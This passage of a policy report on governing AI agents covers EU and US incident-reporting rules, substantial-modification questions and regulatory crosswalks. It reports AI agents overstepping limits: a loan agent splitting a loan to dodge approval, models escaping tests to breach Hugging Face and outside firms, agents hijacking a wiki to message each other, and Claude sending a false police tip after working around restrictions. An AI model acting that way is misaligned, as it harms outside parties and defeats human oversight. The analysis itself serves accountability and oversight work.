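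The definition may also determine whether the loan agent is covered. Under Article 111, if a high-risk system is already in service when the requirements start to apply, they generally cover it only if its design later changes significantly. The Act's preamble equates such a change with a substantial modification. If the bank launches the agent before December 2027, the first major upgrade after that date could make the agent subject to all the requirements.

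Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, finds a lot of room for interpretation in where the line falls. The table applies the definition to four changes to the loan agent, including one to its system prompt (the standing instructions that the scaffolding gives the model).

| Change | Probably no new assessment | Probably a new assessment | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | The bank planned the switch, and the new model stays within the documented limits | The bank did not plan it, and accuracy falls for some groups of applicants | Whether a plan to adopt "the next version" is enough when nobody knows how it will behave |
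| New tool | A currency converter | A payment tool, if the bank had assessed the agent only for recommending credit limits | A tool that the agent finds by itself |
| Learned memory | The bank assessed this kind of memory and set limits on its effects | Memory pushes lending decisions outside those limits | Whether saved notes count as learning, and when a gradual change becomes a modification |
| Changed system prompt | A friendlier greeting | An instruction to assess job applicants as well | Many small edits that together change who gets a loan |

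Planning ahead makes a big difference in all four cases. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A bank that tests its agent with three models and ten tools can later switch among them freely, but it has to do all that testing at the start. A vague promise to keep improving the agent would take no effort, and the rule would be meaningless if authorities accepted one.

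Memory is the hardest part of an agent to fit into the definition, which comes from the EU's general product rules and treats a modification as something a person does on a particular day. Nannini and colleagues argue that choosing tools from a documented list or learning within one session is normal behaviour if the provider assessed it, but they consider memory that builds up across sessions one of the hardest cases. Suppose the bank's agent saves a note each time an employer is slow to confirm a salary, and after six months it refuses most applicants from one company. Nobody changed the agent, and no single note had much effect. The bank could at least find out when the refusals began if it followed Nannini and colleagues' recommendations to save regular snapshots of the agent's memory, tools and policies, compare its behaviour with the original assessment, and set thresholds that trigger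 a review.

The Act is also unclear about changes made in someone else's system. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one vendor updates software that scores patients' risk before surgery. The update makes the scores more accurate, but a second vendor's alarm system, which relies on them, may become less accurate even though nobody has changed it. The same could happen if the credit bureau recalculated its scores.

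Schnurr recommends excluding routine updates from the rule so that fear of a new assessment does not discourage companies from improving their systems. He also suggests that the EU's AI Office consider periodically reviewing whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. Companies that would benefit from a narrow rule, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series in which his paper appeared. His concern about discouraging improvements is still reasonable, since a strict rule could delay security fixes.

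A new assessment may not be a heavy burden for the bank. It requires no outside body, and the EU's guide to its product rules says that companies need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. A new model could affect almost everything, but if the bank has automated its 300 test loans, it can rerun them before every change, whether or not the law counts the change as substantial.

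## Reporting when an agent acts outside its instructions

Suppose the bank's loan agent passes its tests and goes into service, then splits a €12,000 loan into three €4,000 loans, none of which needs an employee's approval. The borrower can afford the loans and repays them. The bank would have nothing to report under the EU AI Act, because nobody was seriously harmed. Under the practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026, an incident occurred as soon as the agent bypassed the approval limit, whether or not the borrower repaid.

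### Two definitions of an incident

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

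For an office agent, the third result is the most likely. If the loan agent refused people because of their ethnic origin, that would be a serious incident even if nobody could prove a financial loss. Lost data is harder to classify. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the permanence of property damage is a factor in the Commission's draft reporting guidance. Even if data counts as property, an agent that deleted a company's database might therefore not cause a serious incident if the company had a backup.

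NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to set the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. These limits can be explicit or implicit. The incident can happen in development, testing or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

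An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If hidden text in a payslip causes the loan agent to pay a stranger, the agencies treat the payment as instructed, so it would normally be a cybersecurity incident and not a control incident. The bank may not know which it was until someone reads the logs. Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether the agent treated the action as permitted. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) reports Google's September disclosure that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, after guessing credentials that it treated as within the test's scope. Whether that was a control incident depends on the limits Google had set.

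When the NSA (2026) announced the practices on 20 October, it described the definition more narrowly than the document does. Its statement refers to actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent", which would leave out an agent that broke its limits without affecting anything. Companies should use the document's definition.

An event can be a control incident without being a serious incident, and vice versa. When the bank's agent and the credit bureau's agent misunderstood each other and recorded a false default, both stayed within their permissions, so there was probably no control incident. But the false record may have breached the woman's data protection rights, which could make it a serious incident in the EU if a high-risk system caused it. The three small loans were a control incident but not a serious incident.

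Under a test based on harm, regulators learn about a dangerous pattern of behaviour only after it has hurt someone. A test based on the operator's limits requires less reporting from careless operators, since a company that sets few limits has few breaches to report. Counting implicit limits helps, but companies will disagree about what was implicit and which actions are "significant". The agencies ask each organisation to set its own severity scores and leave further work on scoring for the future.

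### Deadlines and recipients

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California began requiring it in January 2026 under SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The shorter deadlines in the table apply to more serious cases.

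| Framework | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority in the country where it happened | Binding; in practice from December 2027 for lending |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Binding since August 2025; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
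| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | The same, with serious cybersecurity breaches listed separately | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | The same | Voluntary; available since 2025 as a way to show compliance with Article 55 |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority such as the police | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
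| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| US practices of October 2026 | Control incidents; near-misses also defined | None binding | Affected parties, government and the public | Voluntary |
| Singapore's framework | No fixed trigger | None | No authority | Voluntary |
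| China's 2025 measures on cybersecurity incidents | Cybersecurity incident above a set size, whether or not AI is involved | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical information infrastructure | Provincial cyberspace office; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police | Binding since 1 November 2025 |

California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident covers four kinds of event. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model, and they count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a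 materially greater catastrophic risk. New York's act, as amended in 2026, uses much the same definition. Both laws cover only developers of the largest models, so neither applies to the bank.

Reporting deadlines generally run from when a company becomes aware of an incident or discovers it. A firm that watches its agents closely therefore has to report sooner than one that notices nothing for months, which gives firms a reason to monitor less. Other duties, such as the EU requirement to monitor high-risk systems after release, only partly offset this incentive.

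In the EU, short deadlines need not lead to careless reports, because Article 73 allows a provider to file an incomplete first report and the full one later. The provider must then investigate at once, according to Taylor Wessing, which describes both rules. Under the Commission's template for model providers, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that a company that fails to report may be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

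For the bank, the shortest reporting deadlines come from laws that have little to do with AI. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act gives banks four hours to notify their supervisor after classifying an IT incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Because the bank already has that duty, Article 73(9) of the AI Act may limit its reports under that Act to breaches of fundamental rights. Singapore's financial regulator requires banks to report a severe IT incident within an hour. China's four-hour deadline applies only to larger incidents, such as a leak of a million people's personal data, so a single wrong payment would be far below the threshold. China's 2023 measures on generative AI set no deadline for reporting illegal content. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), which reviews four of China's instruments and initiatives, suggests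 ways to extend the existing rules and drafts.

### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes unintended actions its Claude models took on real websites during tests and internal work, including some sites run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

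In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Probably none of the binding duties in the table required Anthropic to report the tip. Article 73 covers high-risk systems on the EU market, and in practice it does not apply until December 2027. Article 55 is more relevant, since Anthropic sells general-purpose models in the EU and has signed the code of practice. But even if Haiku 4.5 counts as a model with systemic risk, a tip that the police disregarded did not lead to any of the four results in the EU definition. It is also hard to call sending a message through a site that invites messages a cybersecurity breach. Under California's law, the tip did not meet the test of death or injury,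 and the exception for deception covers a model that deceives its developer, not the police. New York's law was not yet in force and would not have changed the answer. Nothing connected the tip to Singapore or China.

The voluntary US practices fit much better, although they appeared eleven days after Anthropic's disclosure. Working around a restriction is close to the core of their definition of a control incident. The tip probably qualifies too, as long as contacting the police was outside the task Anthropic had set. The agencies' word "significant" leaves some room for argument, but a false lead in a murder case could lead detectives to an innocent person. The practices would have called for Anthropic to coordinate with the police as an affected party, notify the government and share information publicly. Anthropic did at least eventually share information publicly.

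If the same tip had gone to a police force in Lyon and led to a wrongful arrest, it might have been a serious incident under EU law, even though the model would have done the same thing. A reporting system meant to reveal how agents behave should cover both cases, but one meant to direct regulators to injured people can reasonably leave out the first.

### OpenAI's agents and the limits of the EU categories

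In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki, wrote roughly 18,000 posts on it and used it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI called this a case of misalignment, similar to others it had already disclosed, and promised a framework for disclosing such events. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but that agents taking over a wiki does not clearly fit either category.

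OpenAI filed a report with the EU, but a Commission spokesman would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI met its duty to report without undue delay. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to file a required report about another incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

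In the United States, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like these. Johnston wants legislators to expand them instead of relying on OpenAI's voluntary framework. The text of SB 53 supports this reading, since an agent that posts on an abandoned wiki injures nobody. Expanding the law would require a threshold, because a law that covered every broken limit could overwhelm the Office of Emergency Services with reports of minor violations, such as an agent opening the wrong folder.

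In the best-known case, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test in July and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

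### The EU inquiries

The Hugging Face breach is one of two cases behind the Commission's inquiries. The other involves an Anthropic model that reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported this on 14 October.

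Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in Dublin the same day that the office had begun enforcing the rules. She did not name the companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five days earlier she had told the AI Act's Scientific Panel that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One of the three topics was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The panel, made up of independent experts who advise the AI Office, had met specially to discuss what the European Commission calls "incidents of loss of control". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the experts worried that many incidents may go unreported.

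On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission told Bloomberg only that it was "currently assessing the replies" to its requests (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected organisations based in the EU. An investigation could lead to a fine of up to 3% of annual sales. So far nobody has found that either company broke the law.

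### Whether the research exemption covers an escaped agent

The companies' best defence may be Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, was less definite, telling Soares that the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as placing on the market, and that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation.

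A Commission official read the Act differently, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce it in the testing phase but that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison makes a good case for such a rule, but the rule is hard to find in the Act. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face. The people who spoke to Bloomberg described a more promising argument, that the incidents could show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission also told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks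 "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main training run. On this view, a company that sells such models in the EU cannot ignore the risks it creates while building them. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) similarly warns companies that a model they never release may still fall under the Act. However, Article 2(8) has no exception for large companies or dangerous models.

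The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. If an agent breaks out of a simulated network, a court might well decide that nobody was testing it in the real world, because it was not supposed to be there. A company that deliberately gives an agent live internet access during an evaluation, as Anthropic did, has a weaker claim to the exemption.

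The exemption would probably not have helped Anthropic with the Philadelphia tip, because Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025, nine months before it wrote to the police. The tip falls outside the EU rules because it caused no serious harm.

Even if the Commission wins the argument about its powers, using them may not achieve much. The AI Office can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, but Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider could say it had shut that model down and switched to another. Pandit suggests checking whether companies keep their code of practice commitments, and possibly cutting off a model's internet access until the provider has fixed the safety problem. For an agent, cutting off access would be more useful than banning the sale of a model the company never planned to sell.

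### Telling the people affected

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the US practices leave victims dangerously exposed. One of the ten practices does call for coordinating with affected parties, and another includes setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate powerful agents, not for those whose systems an agent enters. Because the practices are voluntary, a victim cannot insist that the company notify it, or that it do so quickly.

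The binding AI rules in the table also do little to inform victims, since the reports go to authorities. Victims may have rights under other laws, such as the GDPR, which requires a company to tell people when a breach of their personal data is likely to put them at high risk. The Philadelphia police had no such claim, because the agent had sent them false information and taken nothing. Yet they were the ones who could have used an early warning, for example to check whether the same agent had sent other tips.

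A simple duty to notify would cover much of this. A company that learns its agent has taken an uninstructed action on someone else's system would have to tell the owner within a few days, even without a finding of serious harm. The main drawback is false alarms, because an agent that visits thousands of websites in a day may break the terms of use of many of them. Limiting the duty to actions that changed something, got past a restriction or sent a message would remove most false alarms.

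### The NIST workshop on incident management

NIST had begun working on incidents before the summer breaches. On 14 May 2026 it held a workshop with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere, and announced the resulting report on 2 November. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), future work includes updating its guidelines on cybersecurity incidents, improving how companies collect evidence and share information, and clarifying how responsibility is divided among model developers, deployers and users.

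A NIST presentation, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguished between information sharing and incident reporting, which the October practices place side by side. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, so that everyone can learn. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about a qualifying event. Near-misses seem better suited to information sharing. A company will describe an embarrassing near-miss more frankly to other engineers than to an agency that can fine it, and the lesson is often the same as from an actual incident.

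In May, NIST's own plans were still based on harm. Its slides proposed one workstream on attacks against AI and another on misuse and malfunction, with the second focused on harm to national security and public safety. Five months later, the joint practices defined an incident without requiring harm. The breaches in between may explain the change, but the agencies do not give them as a reason.

If the bank's agent misbehaves because of a fault in the model, the model maker may notice first, from other customers' complaints, but only the bank can see which loans the agent paid out. A four-hour or one-hour deadline leaves no time to work out who should notify whom. The bank's contract with the model maker should name a contact on each side, set a notification time shorter than the bank's own deadlines, and cover uninstructed actions that have not yet harmed anyone.

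## How crosswalks are made and what they show

The EU AI Act and the US practices of October 2026 both provide for incident reports, so a crosswalk would probably put them in the same row. But when the bank's agent split one loan into three, that was an incident only under the US practices. The row would help readers find both rules, but because most official crosswalks have no column for such a difference, it could also lead them to assume that a report under one would satisfy the other.

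### The method, step by step

The most detailed instructions come from Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*. They wrote this NIST method for cybersecurity and privacy documents, but expect it to work for other subjects. They first ask mappers to write down who will use the crosswalk and why. For AI rules, the work then has five steps:

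1. Split each text into single duties. Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains at least five, because overseers must be able to do five different things.
2. Choose the kind of relation to record, such as "A helps to achieve B" or "A is part of B".
3. Compare the duties in pairs. Two texts with 100 duties each give 10,000 pairs, so mappers usually record only the strongest direct relations.
4. Write a reason for each match, so that others can check it.
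5. Ask other experts to review a sample, preferably before mapping the rest.

A plain crosswalk records only that two passages are related and skips most of the second step. NIST's method also offers a more precise style that uses five relations from set theory. The duties in this table are invented.

| Relation of A to B | Duty A | Duty B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Keep logs for at least six months | Delete no log less than six months old |
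| Subset of | Log every payment | Log every tool call |
| Superset of | Log every tool call | Log every payment |
| Intersects with | Log payments and approvals | Log approvals and failures |
| No relationship | Log every payment | Train reviewers |

The mapper also has to specify whether they compared the duties' wording, their meaning or the results of carrying them out. The choice can change how two clauses are classified. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of two NIST clauses on managing identities that are almost identical, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The clauses only intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people.

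The set relations do not record legal force, so a voluntary recommendation can be "equal" to a binding duty. They also cannot express a conflict between duties. Both gaps matter for AI agents. NIST's separate style for duties that support one another includes the relation "contrary" for duties that contradict each other at least in part.

To see how this works for agents, here are four rows that match advice from IMDA with EU law by meaning.

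| Singapore's advice (voluntary) | EU duty (binding, from different dates) | Relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do and whom to contact | AI Act, Article 50(1): let people know that they are dealing with an AI | Intersects with | Singapore adds the agent's powers and a contact; the EU also covers people who are not users, such as an employer's clerk |
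| Require approval before irreversible actions | AI Act, Article 14: let overseers intervene in a high-risk system and stop it | Intersects with | Approval comes before the action; Article 14 generally requires no approval, but does require a way to stop the system |
| Give each agent a unique identity | None in the AI Act | No relationship | A unique identity may still help with the cybersecurity duty in Article 15 |
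| Prevent anyone from deleting records of failures | GDPR: erase personal data on request in many cases | Contrary in part | A failure record may contain personal data that the company has to erase |

Another mapper could reasonably disagree with some of these classifications. For example, someone who compared the measures' results might classify the second row differently, since both can prevent a bad payment. Readers need to see the reason for a match, not just a pair of clause numbers, to decide whether to accept it.

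### Why chains of matches fail

Companies that work under many frameworks can save work by mapping each one to a central framework, such as NIST's, and deriving the other matches from it. With ten frameworks, this takes nine crosswalks instead of 45. But the derived matches can be wrong even if every original match is right.

Suppose framework A requires risk assessment (1), testing (2) and logging (3). Framework B requires logging (3), staff training (4) and human approval (5). Framework C requires human approval (5) and incident reports (6). In set notation:

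A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {3, 4, 5}, C = {5, 6}

A and B overlap because both contain logging, and B and C overlap because both contain approval. But A and C have nothing in common. A company that matched A to C through B might therefore treat its logs as evidence of human approval.

Some chains are safe, as long as the mapper used the same units and the same basis of comparison in both steps.

| A to B | B to C | What follows for A and C |
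|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any relation | The same relation as B to C |
| Subset of | Subset of | A is a subset of C |
| Superset of | Superset of | A is a superset of C |
| Subset of | No relationship | No relationship |
| Superset of | Intersects with | They share something, perhaps very little |
| Subset of | Intersects with | They may share nothing |
| Intersects with | Intersects with | They may share nothing |

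These rules do not work on a plain crosswalk, because it does not record which relation holds. Scarfone and colleagues also warn against assuming that A supports B in the same way that B supports C.

Joining two crosswalks can match provisions on different subjects. *Crosswalk 2*, which compares NIST's framework with Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, pairs NIST's advice on retiring systems safely (Govern 1.7) with Japanese advice on giving stakeholders information after the use of a system ends, and notes the difference. A second table on NIST's website pairs Govern 1.7 with a clause on "operation and monitoring" in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Software that joined the two rows would match the Japanese advice about systems no longer in use with an ISO clause about running them.

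### The official crosswalks

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists the mappings available for its AI Risk Management Framework. Some are official only in a loose sense, because companies and industry groups may submit their own. According to NIST, listing a crosswalk does not imply that NIST endorses the other document or that either document fully covers the other. The table lists the four crosswalks most relevant to agents. AI Verify is IMDA's framework for testing AI systems, separate from its framework for agents.

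| Matched with NIST's work | Date | Listed provider | How fine the units are | Anything on agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify | October 2023 | NIST | 19 broad NIST categories, against single checks and whole groups of checks | No |
| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business | September 2024 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 39 topics, against sections of the guidelines | No |
| AI Verify, second version | May 2025 | Singapore's IMDA | 212 actions from NIST's generative AI profile, against single checks | No |
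| ISO/IEC 42001 | Undated; uses the standard's final draft | Microsoft | NIST's subcategories, against single clauses | No |

According to MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, the NIST (2023) crosswalk with AI Verify was the first joint mapping that either the US or Singapore had completed with another government. But its units are so broad that many rows are uninformative. For example, NIST's category on a culture that considers and communicates risk is matched to every fairness check, from 7.1 to 7.9. An organisation could have an excellent risk culture without having run any of those checks, and the table includes no explanation of how they are related.

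The second crosswalk is much finer, with NIST (2025) and IMDA matching each action to between one and four checks. In 2023, 13 of the 19 categories matched at least one of AI Verify's checks on human agency and oversight, but in 2025 only one of the 212 actions did. Some of the drop must come from the texts, since the second crosswalk uses the generative AI profile instead of the main framework. Still, it suggests that broad units make two frameworks look more alike than they are.

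The finer table has problems too. NIST's subcategory Govern 3.2 is about roles in human oversight of AI, and the profile suggests five actions under it. The crosswalk matches four of them to an accountability check and one to a security check, so a bank that searched the table for "oversight" would miss all five. The crosswalk also matches 19 different actions to a single accountability check, 9.10.1. Because the actions differ, they can't all be equivalent to that check. Most are probably subsets or partial overlaps, but the table doesn't show which are which.

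Japan's crosswalk comes closest to describing relations because it has a column for similarities and differences. NIST and Japan had already compared definitions in NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, in April 2024. In the second crosswalk, 33 of the 39 topics, including human oversight and incidents, have the entry "No differences noted". According to a footnote, this entry means that no major conceptual differences were found, and differences may still exist. A reader who copies the rows into a spreadsheet could easily lose that footnote.

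Microsoft's table for ISO/IEC 42001 needs some proofreading. Checking three rows against the clause titles elsewhere in the same table and against NIST's text gives these results:

- Govern 3.2, on human oversight, has a match labelled "B.3.2 Management review inputs". Elsewhere B.3.2 is "AI roles and responsibilities", and "Management review inputs" is 9.3.2. Roles would make more sense here, but a reader cannot be sure which clause Microsoft meant.
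- Map 1.4, on the business value of a system, has a match labelled "B.2.2 Customers". Elsewhere B.2.2 is "AI policy" and "Customers" is B.10.4.
- Govern 1.7, on retiring a system, has only the clause on operation and monitoring as a match. The two are related at best, since monitoring a system does not retire it.

NIST requires a listed crosswalk to reflect NIST's own framework accurately, but states no such requirement for the other document. Both labelling mistakes are on the ISO side.

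INCITS/AI, a US standards committee, supplied two more crosswalks in August 2025. The crosswalk for an impact assessment standard uses NIST's broad categories. The one for a risk management standard is divided only by NIST's four functions, so all of Govern is in one row. A bank could use that crosswalk to find a chapter, but not to decide whether an agent meets a particular clause.

### Missing crosswalks for agents and EU rules

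None of the entries on NIST's list concerns agents. The contents and annexes of version 1.5 of Singapore's agent framework list no crosswalk to NIST's framework, although AlgeriaTech reports that there is one. The outlet may have meant the AI Verify crosswalks, which cover a different document.

NIST's list covers the EU hardly any better. Its only EU entry dates from January 2023 and covers the proposed AI Act. The EU adopted the final text more than a year later, so the entry is a poor guide to the law that now applies. The list also has no entry for the new European standards.

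European standards bodies also make crosswalks. A harmonised standard normally includes an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements they support. These crosswalks have legal consequences because they set out which requirements the presumption of compliance covers. They map only from the standard to EU law, so the bank could not use one to check whether following Singapore's advice is enough.

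Even a good crosswalk goes out of date when the frameworks it compares are revised. Japan issued version 1.1 of its guidelines in March 2025, according to CSIS (2025), six months after the crosswalk with NIST. NIST is revising its own framework, which could affect every crosswalk it lists.

### Academic and commercial crosswalks

Companies and researchers have started to make their own crosswalks. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes three "gates" that an AI system must pass at each stage of its life: one for measured performance, one for governance and one for environmental impact. The paper maps the gates to the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and the IEEE 7000 series, a set of engineering standards on ethics. A gate with a numerical threshold is more useful to an engineer than a general principle, but Catapang leaves testing the gates to later work.

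The paper also shows how a crosswalk can obscure which sources are legally binding. It describes all three sources as "high-level guidance", although only the AI Act is law. It also dates the Act to 2021, the year the Commission proposed it. Catapang considers the Act less prescriptive about data curation and reducing bias, which is hard to reconcile with Article 10. That article requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for likely biases and take measures against them.

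Tech Jack Solutions' *The Agentic Governance Convergence* goes further, arguing that NIST's framework, the EU AI Act and guidance from CISA and partner agencies all point to the same four controls for agents, and that these controls have therefore "stopped being suggestions". The table compares the four controls with the two older texts, NIST's framework and the EU AI Act.

| Control | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems (binding) | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (voluntary) |
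|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Effective oversight, but generally no approval in advance | A documented oversight process, with no set points for approval |
| Agent identity | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Limited privileges | Not named, though security and risk duties may lead there | Not named |
| Kill switch | A stop button or similar procedure | Someone responsible for overriding or switching off the system |

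Only the kill switch has a clear basis in both texts. NIST's separate work on agent identity does recommend individual identities and limited permissions, so all four controls are sensible. But agreement among voluntary documents doesn't make any of them binding, even if it influences supervisors.

The same mistake makes attractive marketing. HUMMBL's *One Program. Five Frameworks* puts Singapore's agent framework in a matrix beside the EU AI Act and a Colorado law, and promises "Build once, comply everywhere". But the frameworks treat human approval differently, for example. It can lower an agent's assessed risk under Singapore's framework without changing the agent's class under the EU AI Act.

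Other commercial crosswalks are more careful. The research firm Forrester mapped the 39 controls in its security framework for agents to five sources and found that 15 match all five. It concedes that controls often use the same words in different contexts. Two of the sources, NIST's framework and the EU AI Act, describe what organisations should do, while a third, MITRE ATLAS, catalogues ways to attack AI systems. A match with the Act may mean that a control helps a company comply, but a match with ATLAS can only mean that it helps against an attack, so a total that counts both has no clear meaning.

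Microsoft maps its open-source toolkit for governing agents to several frameworks, including Singapore's, and asks users to report any case where the software does not do what a mapping page claims. This review is useful because readers can compare the claims with working code, but it tests only whether a control exists, not whether Microsoft has interpreted the framework correctly.

### Whether two mappers would agree

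Readers could judge how far to trust a crosswalk if two experts mapped the same pair of documents separately and compared their results. The AI Verify crosswalks and the Japanese concepts crosswalk report no such test. NIST's mapping method recommends a review to reduce individual bias, but does not include measuring agreement between mappers.

The published results suggest that agreement between crosswalks could be low. Official mappers noted no differences between NIST's framework and Japan's guidelines on 85% of topics. *Cross-Framework Mapping*, a commercial database from TheArtOfService, gives the same pair 23% coverage. The database splits the texts differently and counts something else, so comparing the two figures is not a fair test of agreement. But a manager who saw only the 85% figure would expect much less remaining work than one who saw only the 23% figure.

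The database is also inconsistent in places. The page with the 23% figure lists 23 mapped controls and 20 gaps at the top, but 10 "directly mapped" controls and 33 gaps in the text below. The 23% matches the second count, since 10 out of 43 is 23% and 23 out of 43 would be 53%. TheArtOfService reports 21% in the other direction, from NIST to Japan. The two directions normally differ because the documents have different numbers of controls. It is harder to explain why another TheArtOfService page, which compares the Japanese guidelines with a road safety standard, counts 13 controls in the guidelines instead of 43.

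A proper test would have two people judge the same pairs without seeing each other's answers. The simple percentage of agreement is misleading here, because most pairs are obviously unrelated. Suppose the experts compare NIST's 72 subcategories with the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001, which makes 2,736 pairs. Each marks 200 pairs as related, but they choose the same pair only 100 times. They also agree that 2,436 pairs are unrelated, so their overall agreement is

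(100 + 2,436) ÷ 2,736 = 92.7%.

That sounds excellent, although each expert rejected half of the other's matches. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. Two people who each marked 200 pairs at random would agree on about 86.4% of them. Kappa is therefore

(0.927 − 0.864) ÷ (1 − 0.864) ≈ 0.46,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The counts are invented, but any crosswalk with few matches among many pairs would have the same problem.

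The test would also work with a language model as one of the two mappers. This matters because software presumably makes many of the commercial matches. TheArtOfService advertises more than 430,000 mappings across 716 frameworks, and a person would need about 36,000 hours to check them at five minutes each. If a model agreed with an expert as often as a second expert did, a company could reasonably use the model for a first draft. The company would still need a person to review the matches that affect binding duties, since the model and the expert might make the same mistake.

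### Less duplicated work or false assurance

The main argument for crosswalks is that they save money. The AI Verify Foundation, which promotes Singapore's testing framework, presents its crosswalk with NIST as a step towards harmonising international frameworks and reducing companies' costs of meeting several sets of requirements. Modulos' *Answer every framework from the same controls* describes a library of 929 controls from 26 frameworks, with 453 controls that serve two or more frameworks. A company using the library can assess a shared control once. If a test fails, the software reopens the control in every framework that relies on it.

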